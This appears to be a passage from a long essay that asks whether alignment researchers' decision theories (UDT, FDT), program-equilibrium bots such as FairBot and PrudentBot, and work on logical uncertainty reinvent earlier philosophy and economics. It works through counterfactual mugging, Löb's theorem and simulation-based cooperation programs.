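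Some philosophers had defended standard decision theory by saying that if a theory leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves to a plan, the theory isn't at fault. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham argued against this defense and described a rule he called cohesive decision theory. An agent who follows it does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, given the probabilities she held before she had any evidence. Footnote 34 of the paper is an early discussion of the idea that people in AI safety call updatelessness.

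Meacham's rule is the closest of the four to UDT. But Dai posted UDT in 2009 and Meacham's paper came out in 2010, so neither is a good example of reinvention. When Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT in 2017, they named both men as predecessors.

| Theory | What it evaluates | From which standpoint | Which "what if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier (1986) | Dispositions | Before dealing with other people | What if I were disposed to act this way? |
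| McClennen | Plans | When the agent adopts the plan | What if I carried out this plan? |
| Fisher | Dispositions | Before the decision problem | What if I were disposed to act this way? |
| Meacham | Complete strategies | Before any evidence | What if I had bound myself to this? |
| UDT | Policies | Before any observation | What if my program followed this policy? |
| FDT | Outputs of a decision function | *Ex ante*, in its usual version | What if this function gave a different output? |

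In the first five rows, the standpoint hardly differs. The last column differs more, and most of what FDT added is there.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make a similar comparison more formally in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They classify decision theories using causal diagrams with extra nodes for the mechanisms behind each variable, such as the rule that produces an agent's choice. They treat CDT, EDT and FDT as competing answers to the same question of how an agent's decision should affect her beliefs about what will happen. That is hard to square with the claim that FDT addresses a different question.

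### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, isolates the standpoint. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she must decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

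½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The predictor needn't be perfect. If he is right with probability *a* whichever policy she has, paying is better when 5,000*a* − 50 > 5,000(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above 0.505.

An agent who follows CDT refuses, because paying now would only cause her to lose $100. An agent who follows EDT also refuses, because she has seen the coin land tails, and paying isn't evidence that it landed heads.

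She pays under Meacham's rule because she would have bound herself to pay, and under UDT because the paying policy looked better beforehand. Fisher's theory and Gauthier's 1986 theory also favor paying, as long as she had the disposition to pay before the toss. McClennen's resolute chooser pays if she planned to. If she first hears of the game after the coin has landed, she has no plan to carry out, but a UDT agent still pays.

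An agent following FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it would also pay. When she observes something, she changes which of her outputs she imagines to be different, rather than ruling out the cases she didn't observe. Here she imagines a different output for "the coin landed tails", and she still counts the heads case when she adds up the results. Demski allows for versions of FDT that do update, and an agent following one of those would refuse.

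Gauthier later changed his theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the later version, from 1994. In that version, an agent should continue with a plan only if she expects to do better than if she had never adopted it. If the coin lands tails, an agent who planned to pay is $100 worse off than if she had never made that plan, so on a literal reading she should refuse. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she should still leave the $1,000, because without her plan the other box would have been empty. UDT therefore goes further than Gauthier's 1994 theory, but not further than his 1986 theory.

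Another version of the problem replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor picks a distant digit that the agent has never calculated. If the digit is odd, he asks her for $100, and if it is even, he pays her $10,000 provided she would have paid the $100 had it been odd. He then shows her a proof that it is odd.

CDT and EDT still favor refusing. For the others, the result depends on whether the agent could have been uncertain about the digit. In standard probability theory, an ideal agent gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. By those probabilities, the policy of paying was always worth −$100, not $4,950, so she wouldn't have bound herself to it under Meacham's rule. A less ideal agent who planned or formed her disposition when she thought the digit was equally likely to be even or odd should pay, as with the coin.

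UDT can go either way because its definition mentions observations, and calculating a digit isn't an observation in the ordinary sense. Suppose the agent is partway through the calculation and becomes steadily more confident that the digit is odd. If *e* is her probability that it is even, paying is the better policy when

10,000 × *e* > 100 × (1 − *e*)

or when *e* is above 1/101, which is about 1%. So someone who designs an updateless agent has to decide how much of its own thinking it should ignore. That problem doesn't arise for philosophers who assume that rational agents know all of mathematics. UDT's defenders did find a new problem here, though they didn't solve it by stating UDT.

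### What is left for FDT

FDT's formula makes the remaining difference exact. Let V be the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and *x* what she has observed. Writing do(…) for setting a variable by hand and changing only what depends on it, Yudkowsky and Soares define the choices under the two theories as

CDT: argmax E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*), over all acts *a*

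FDT: argmax E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)), over all acts *a*

A CDT agent compares her options by imagining changes to her physical act, while an FDT agent imagines changes to the output of her decision function, which would also change the choices of her copies.

Meacham's rule shows how much this adds, since it can be combined with either a causal or an evidential "what if". In the XOR blackmail problem, an agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She receives a letter asking for $1,000 from a perfect predictor who knows whether the house has termites. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

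An ordinary EDT agent pays because paying would prove that she has no termites, even though it can't affect whether they are there. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to show that FDT beats EDT. But even an agent who reasons evidentially will refuse if she chooses her policy before the letter arrives, so Meacham's rule already gives the same answer as FDT.

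Meacham's rule gives a different answer from FDT when copies have no causal connection. Suppose humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe independently build agents with the same decision function, and the two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent could have affected the other by committing in advance, so a causal version of Meacham's rule favors defecting, as does any disposition theory that counts only what the disposition causes. Under FDT both agents cooperate, because they compute the same function.

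An evidential version of the rule also favors cooperating, but it gives the wrong answer by FDT's standards when the predictor in Newcomb's problem only checks for a gene that one-boxers tend to have. A policy of taking one box is good evidence of having the gene, so the evidential agent takes one box, while an FDT agent takes both.

| Case | Meacham's rule, causal | Meacham's rule, evidential | FDT |
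|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem with a gene | Take both | Take one | Take both |

Neither version matches FDT in every row. FDT adds the claim that only some correlations without a causal link should count, and that mathematics explains which ones.

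Even the first half of this claim has precedents. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that people who reason alike should cooperate because they will reach the same conclusion. A commenter under *On Functional Decision Theory* points to a 1991 argument by John Leslie. Leslie wrote that if someone with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, she ensures that the clone kills one too. He called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box, using causal graphs that represent the agent's decision as well as her act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later defense of FDT, Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein credit Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier with related ideas.

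A correspondent whose comments appear in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggested a more modest description of the advance. On this view, people don't know how to formalize a problem that contains a very good predictor, but their decision theories aren't wrong. FDT lets them formalize the problem, and game theorists can then use their usual methods. This would still be a useful contribution, but only if people can write down the graph FDT requires.

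### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

FDT has no general method for working out what would happen if a function had a different output. If a function outputs "one box" for some input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336, so an FDT agent who imagines a different output is supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They want an operator that takes any mathematical statement and returns the probabilities as they would be if it were true, but nobody knows how to define one. Their formula avoids the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct graph of how other things depend on the function.

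They think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But those mathematicians don't know which is contradictory, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain what her function outputs and still has to imagine it giving another output.

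Schwarz raised three problems with this. The first comes from proof by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives an absurdity. But she can derive anything from an impossible supposition. If FDT agents reason this way, it is true that the second box would have been empty if the function had output "two boxes", and equally true that the box would have contained a million dollars, or a round square.

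Schwarz's second problem is about probability. An agent who supposes that her function gave a different output presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the function gave its actual output. If it does, she would be certain of inconsistent statements, so her degrees of belief would no longer be probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's theorem, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

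The third problem is how much else to change when an agent imagines FDT giving a different output. Suppose FDT outputs B in one decision problem and C in another. If the agent imagines it outputting A in the first, she must also decide whether it still outputs C in the second. If it doesn't, she might choose an act in the first because of what a different act would bring about in the second.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. The laws of physics rely on mathematics, so he ends up with a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. Thinking about such a world doesn't help an agent choose between boxes. He says that without an account of which worlds to consider, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

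Schwarz also suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That may be false, but it isn't impossible, since there could be agents who choose A. FDT would then avoid the difficulties about mathematics, but its "what if" would become very like Gauthier's and Fisher's. The alien's agent in the prisoner's dilemma might then be different from the human's, and FDT would need another reason for cooperating.

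### When two systems run the same algorithm

An FDT agent also has to know where else her function is being computed, and MacAskill thinks there may be no fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two compute the same function depends on what the sign means abroad, and nothing inside the calculators determines that. If it means "negative", they compute different functions, but if it means "positive", they compute the same function and write the answers differently.

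Whether a predictor's model of the agent runs her algorithm also depends on how its outputs are interpreted. She should take one box if it does and both if it doesn't. Under a loose enough interpretation, some part of the American economy might even run her algorithm, so she would have to imagine the economy changing with her decision.

MacAskill has a related objection about sharp boundaries. His argument starts with a case where a gene influences both what people choose and what is in the box. If the process that fills the box changes in tiny steps to become more like a person making predictions, then at one of those steps FDT switches from recommending two boxes to recommending one.

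Levinstein and Soares accept that a full statement of FDT needs both an account of impossible suppositions and a measure of similarity between algorithms. They leave both for later and argue that FDT's verdicts are clear enough in the cases they discuss. That argument is reasonable for exact copies but less so for predictors, who rarely run an exact copy of the person they are predicting.

### Criticism and repairs in 2026

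In *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published by June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that these gaps leave FDT without any content. He asks whether changing one algorithm's output would change the output of a similar algorithm. For example, would changing his own algorithm's output change his brother's, or would changing Claude Opus 4.6's change Claude Opus 4.7's? FDT needs an answer even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor's simulation is exact.

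The obvious repair to FDT is to have the agent use ordinary evidence, comparing how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm outputs A with how much she would expect if she learned that it outputs B. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. The agent would take one box when the predictor only checks for a gene, and she would give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. FDT was designed to avoid both results.

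She might count her choice as evidence only about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. He replies with a case in which an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is now evidence about an algorithm, so she again refrains from smoking. This is a strong argument against using correlation to define the dependence FDT needs, though it doesn't prove that no other definition could work.

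A commenter under the post thought philosophers of mind had already made progress on the calculators. David Chalmers has an account of when a physical system implements a computation, based on how the system's parts interact. The commenter took it to imply that the two calculators run one algorithm with different labels. Another reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends FDT's recommendations but leaves the objection about impossible suppositions to people who know more about it.

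Pragmatic FDT, a repair from the same year, drops both definitions. The agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for a relabeling that matches her own choices to those of some other process, such as a predictor's simulation. She checks the match as a programmer would, by reading the code or by trying many inputs and looking for one where the outputs differ. She acts on the match if doing so has a higher expected value than following CDT, and otherwise she follows CDT. MacAskill's calculators match once she adds or removes the minus signs, whatever the signs really mean.

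In Newcomb's problem, let *m* be her probability that the match is real. If it isn't, her choice has no bearing on what is in box B, and taking only B costs her $1,000. If it is real and the simulation is perfect, taking only B gains her $999,000. She takes one box when

999,000 × *m* > 1,000 × (1 − *m*)

or when *m* is above 0.001. If the predictor only checks for a gene, she finds no match that she could test, so she takes both boxes.

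Pragmatic FDT accepts MacAskill's sharp boundaries. An agent takes both boxes if the predictor guesses from her nationality, because that guess doesn't track her reasoning. She takes one box if there is a good simulation of her, and both again if she is clever enough to tell she isn't the simulation. But the theory can fail against a predictor who rewards agents for choosing their second-best option. It also makes the right choice depend on the agent's skill at finding matches, so two agents in the same situation with the same goals may have to act differently. This is normal for a decision procedure, though it would be strange for a criterion of rightness.

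### Where the new part came from

One can arrive at updatelessness without asking the design question. Gauthier came close by asking about agreements, McClennen by asking about changing preferences, and Meacham by asking about binding.

The emphasis on copies comes more from thinking about software, which is easy to copy. Dai described UDT as a program that receives an input and picks an output, in a world made up of other programs that may run it, so it is natural to ask what happens everywhere the program runs. But Hofstadter and Leslie had already asked about people who reason alike, though neither was planning to build agents.

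The most distinctive part of FDT is that agents reason by supposing mathematical falsehoods, but an engineer can compare designs without doing so. She can suppose that she installs a machine that pays in counterfactual mugging, or one that refuses, and both are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who reasons roughly this way, asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject the idea because the predictor has modeled the function she actually uses, so she would still have to imagine the predictor's model changing to match. An engineer who chooses before the predictor looks at the machine doesn't have this problem.

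The problem arises when an existing machine has to work out for itself what to do. It's an algorithmic question what the machine should calculate, so the different-questions defense is partly right about where FDT's new part came from. But FDT doesn't yet answer that question, because a computer could run the calculation only if somebody gave it the graph.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects even this limited defense. He says that decision theories are about which choices are rational, not about how to program an AI, and that people interested only in programming shouldn't claim to have improved on the philosophers' theories. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post called this "tendentious" because it settles the argument by definition. But Yudkowsky and Soares did claim to have improved on those theories. Pragmatic FDT is easier to defend as an answer to a builder's question, but only because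 it leaves out the impossible suppositions that set FDT apart from the philosophers' proposals.

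## Does the reply hold for programs that cooperate by reading each other's code?

The different-questions defense fails for programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, because economists and computer scientists had already asked how to write such a program. The alignment researchers who worked on the problem don't need the defense, though, because they found a better answer.

The setting is again Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), but each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". An FDT agent has to know somehow that another player is computing the same function as she is, whereas these programs can examine each other's code.

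### Cooperating with an exact copy

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs to make sense of Hofstadter's argument for cooperation between people who reason alike. Anatol Rapoport had already suggested this argument in 1966 for fully rational players. Howard replaced the players with programs rather than trying to settle what "rational" means. He used the economist Ken Binmore's idea of players who can read each other's Gödel numbers, which encode their programs.

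If two programs each choose a move by simulating the other, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Howard's alternative, which he called MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect all play each other once, with each player scoring 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each MIRROR meets four copies of itself and five defectors, and scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13. Each defector scores 9 × 1 = 9.

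A program can't simply contain its own full text, because that text would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Howard's program consists of instructions followed by a copy of them in quotation marks. It checks that the opponent's code begins with the quoted text and then repeats that text in quotation marks. He printed a working version in BASIC.

When his paper was about to go to press, Howard learned that the economist Preston McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz then published it again in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which introduced the name and gave a general definition. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. If both players submit the exact-copy program, each gets 2. If one of them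 submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

Tennenholtz also proved the much more general result that players can sustain any combination of payoffs that their independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others can hold her down to. In this game that amount is 1, since a player can always defect. Suppose both programs contain the instruction that player one always cooperates and player two cooperates 60% of the time, and each defects if the texts don't match. Player one expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and player two expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Both do better than 1, so neither gains by submitting a different program.

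Economists already knew of similar arrangements outside computing. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats program equilibrium as a sophisticated form of conditional commitment, and its other examples include legal contracts and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price.

The exact-copy program is fragile because it compares texts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, although the computer ignores comments. Howard had already noticed that extra spaces have the same effect. If five of ten MIRRORs contain an extra space, each of the ten scores 13, as if the other five were defectors. Ten identical MIRRORs would score 18 each.

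Howard said that cooperating with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation was "a genuine problem." He suggested comparing only the part of each program that handles the prisoner's dilemma. This would let otherwise different programs cooperate, but an extra space in that part of either program would still prevent cooperation.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, instead looked for combinations of acts that fit every program's rule for responding to the others. But there may be several such combinations or none. If two programs each copy the other's act, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no combination fits.

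### FairBot and Löb's theorem

After a MIRI workshop in 2013, Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and two colleagues took up Howard's problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They wanted a program that could cooperate with opponents whose code differed from its own but would never cooperate with one that defected against it.

The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs once each program is encoded as a number. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too.

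It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each is looking for a proof about the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with their code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write □φ for "PA contains a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that φ is true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this formula only when it also proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system then proves that PA contains no proof of φ. This is equivalent to proving that adding "φ is false" to PA causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so adding "φ is false" must lead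 to a contradiction, which means PA already proves φ.

Now suppose two programmers have each written a FairBot in a different language. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". The proof has five steps:

1. □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*. This is just what the two programs do: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two halves of step 1.
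3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of each.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from steps 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" as φ.

So PA proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each one finds such a proof when it searches, and therefore cooperates. The proof never compares the two programs' source code. The programs can even search in different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common core strong enough for the argument.

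### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second check picks out opponents whose cooperation depends on how others behave.

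| Program | Payoff against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the second check. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to rule out that PA is inconsistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes this check in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

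The check on a third party is essential. Suppose a program bases its choice only on what it can prove about how the opponent will treat it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as an unconditional cooperator does. The program can't tell FairBot from the unconditional cooperator, so it has to cooperate with both.

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot against readers who may prefer FairBot for its generosity. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so in a sense it is cooperating with her. Nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends. But they don't claim that PrudentBot is the best possible program. No program does best against every opponent, because somebody could always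 write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### An old question with a new answer

In 1988, Howard posed the problem that FairBot solves. Barasz and colleagues cite Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz for the exact-copy program, and say that Tennenholtz "reproduced" the earlier result. They describe the program's brittleness at some length, but don't mention that Howard had pointed it out. They also discuss van der Hoek and colleagues' attempt to make cooperation more stable, and credit the proof that two FairBots cooperate to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, but they never say that their own question is different.

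It would be hard to argue that alignment theory asks a different question here. Howard exhibited his program, a computer could run it, and no opponent could exploit it, which is a worst-case guarantee. His answer therefore already had all three features that are supposed to set alignment research apart. Later work even took computing time into account. Tennenholtz had allowed only programs without loops, which always stop. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, a 2009 paper by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, allowed programs in general and reduced each player's payoff according to how long her program ran.

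FairBot was less algorithmic than MIRROR in one respect. PA has infinitely many proofs, so a program that looks for one may search forever. Barasz and colleagues represented their agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than programs because this made the proofs easier. They added that a FairBot with a limit on proof length would behave the same way if the limit was high enough.

The motives don't fit the defense either, because in this case a computer scientist had the engineering motive and the alignment researchers were closer to philosophy. Tennenholtz was thinking about software that acts for its users, such as programs that bid for people on eBay. Barasz and colleagues were inspired by philosophers' alternatives to CDT and EDT, and compared their game to Newcomb's problem. They wrote that their theorems show only that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is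 practical.

The priority charge still fails, because the answer is new. Barasz and colleagues proved that FairBot and PrudentBot treat any two opponents alike if PA can prove that those opponents always act alike. The exact-copy program doesn't, since it cooperates with itself but defects against a rewritten version of itself. No one could have obtained FairBot by restating Howard's or Tennenholtz's results. Löb's theorem was almost 60 years old by then, but its use here was original, and so was the kind of robustness it made possible. A defender of this work can cite what Barasz and colleagues proved without discussing what the economists were asking.

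### Proofs, simulations and partial transparency

People have since worked on both of FairBot's practical problems: proofs may be too long, and some opponents are too complicated to prove anything about. The 2016 paper on the bounded version of Löb's theorem deals with agents whose proofs have a limited length. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who also wrote about bounded optimality, continued this work in 2022 with DupocBot, essentially a bounded FairBot, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate.

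They also described its opposite, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, but they couldn't work out what would happen when it met DupocBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem for one exactly specified proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and making the same swap in any proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which gives CupodBot 0 with the payoffs used here. The same swap shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, because two DupocBots cooperate.

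PrudentBot is harder to adapt. It has to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail, and such a proof may be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open problem about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no short contradictions. A designer can avoid the difficulty by giving the second check a higher limit, but nobody knows whether the higher limit is necessary.

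None of this helps much if the opponent is a large neural network, since people may be unable to prove anything useful about its output. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation, which Howard had rejected because it never ends. Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, which ends the process. With ε = 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average.

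The program also gives opponents a reason to cooperate. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p*. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1, and the other side's cooperation is worth 2 to her. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

1 − *p* + 2(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

which is highest at *p* = 1 whenever ε is below ½. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that always cooperates gets 2 and one that always defects gets 1.2. The extra 0.2 is what the defector gains from the occasions when Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking. So it is slightly exploitable, which FairBot isn't, but it needs only to run its opponent, not to understand it.

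It behaves rather like tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld generalized this into a method for turning strategies for repeated games into programs for games played only once, and proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. People designing programs could then use some of what economists know about repeated games.

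The method fails with three players because each program would have to simulate two others. With ε = 0.1, every simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, so their number would keep growing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, then passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so that they stop sooner. These programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than the others could force her to be. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

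So they took their target from Tennenholtz and their strategies from repeated games, and shared Barasz and colleagues' aim of cooperation that survives a rewrite of the code. Other recent papers also draw on both literatures. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot argument in an appendix. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), on language models that play these games, starts from Tennenholtz's definition. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) cites Tennenholtz and Fortnow alongside Barasz and colleagues.

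Duclaux and colleagues combined the two lines of work in an experiment with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and several that rely on simulation. They let the more successful programs become more common over time, much as Howard had imagined in 1988. Every population they simulated ended up cooperating fully, and DupocBot was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. But the eight didn't include an exact-copy program, so the experiment doesn't compare the alignment researchers' solution with the older one.

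Duclaux and colleagues also dropped the assumption that programs can read all of each other's code. Suppose each player can always change what her program does without changing what the other program can read of it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if neither player randomizes over programs, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. They compare the result to Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that a signal is worth including in an employment contract only if it adds information about what the employee did.

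## Does the reply hold for the theory of uncertainty about mathematics?

The different-questions defense is partly right about logical uncertainty. Most of the philosophers who wrote about it wanted to know what a reasonable person may believe before she has worked everything out, whereas MIRI's researchers wanted an algorithm. But a few philosophers had also wanted one, and forecasting researchers had already developed much of the betting argument MIRI's researchers relied on.

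FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, shows why an agent might need such an algorithm. Its choice depends only on whether it finds a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an alternative that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow, in which an agent assigns a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" and revises it while searching for a proof.

### Why probability theory requires certainty

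If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, every mathematical truth implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the claim is false, the same argument makes her certain that it is false. The rule therefore lets her give the claim a probability of 1 or 0, but not the 10% that most people would give before looking it up. It assumes that she is certain of everything that follows from what she is already certain of, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

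The usual betting argument for the laws of probability leads to the same conclusion. Suppose she will pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7. If it isn't a 7, she is certain to lose her 10 cents, because the digit couldn't have been anything else. According to the argument, anyone who accepts bets that are certain to lose money is irrational. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can arrange such a loss just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't.

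The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1967 that the theory of personal probability would require anyone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. No sensible person would spend $5 on computer time to win $1. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking.

### What the philosophers asked

I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking, without any new observation, and in 1977 he applied the idea to computer chess. The rules determine whether a position is a win, but a program can't search every line of play, so it can treat its estimate as a probability and revise it as it searches further. Good was therefore partly asking how to build a program. He also suggested weaker rules of consistency for limited reasoners,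 but he had no general method for setting the probability of a mathematical statement.

Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, asked how consistent someone must be if she doesn't know everything that follows from her beliefs. He judged her by what is possible as far as she knows, rather than by what is logically possible. On this view, paying 10 cents for the ticket is irrational only once she knows that the digit isn't a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues complain that relaxing the rules this way leaves open what probability she should assign before she finds out. By Hacking's standard, she could just as reasonably pay 90 cents.

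Daniel Garber's question came from the philosophy of science. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for decades. Physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory, but on the standard Bayesian account, a fact they were already certain of couldn't make any theory more probable. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, proposed that the physicists had learned a new fact, that the theory implies the orbit.

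Suppose a physicist gives relativity a probability of 20%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it implies the orbit if it is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. When she learns that it does imply the orbit, her probability for relativity rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

Garber needed her uncertainty about a logical fact only to make sense of how scientists reason, so he didn't need a procedure that would produce the 90% and the 30%.

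Haim Gaifman came closer to one in 2004, when he asked how someone with limited powers of deduction should reason and could assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. He applied the laws of probability only within the limited set of sentences she is considering, which can change as she thinks. For example, about one in 230 whole numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. Someone who knows nothing else about such a number might give it a 1/230 chance of being prime, then double this to 1/115 after noticing that its last digit is odd.

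The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that one can think of a system of inductive logic as "a design for a 'learning machine'" (quoted in Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*). He wanted a language rich enough for the whole of empirical science, with probabilities that people could use. Mercier and colleagues take computability as the ideal form of this usability. So the defense describes Hacking and Garber fairly well, but not Good or Putnam.

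### A market in mathematical statements

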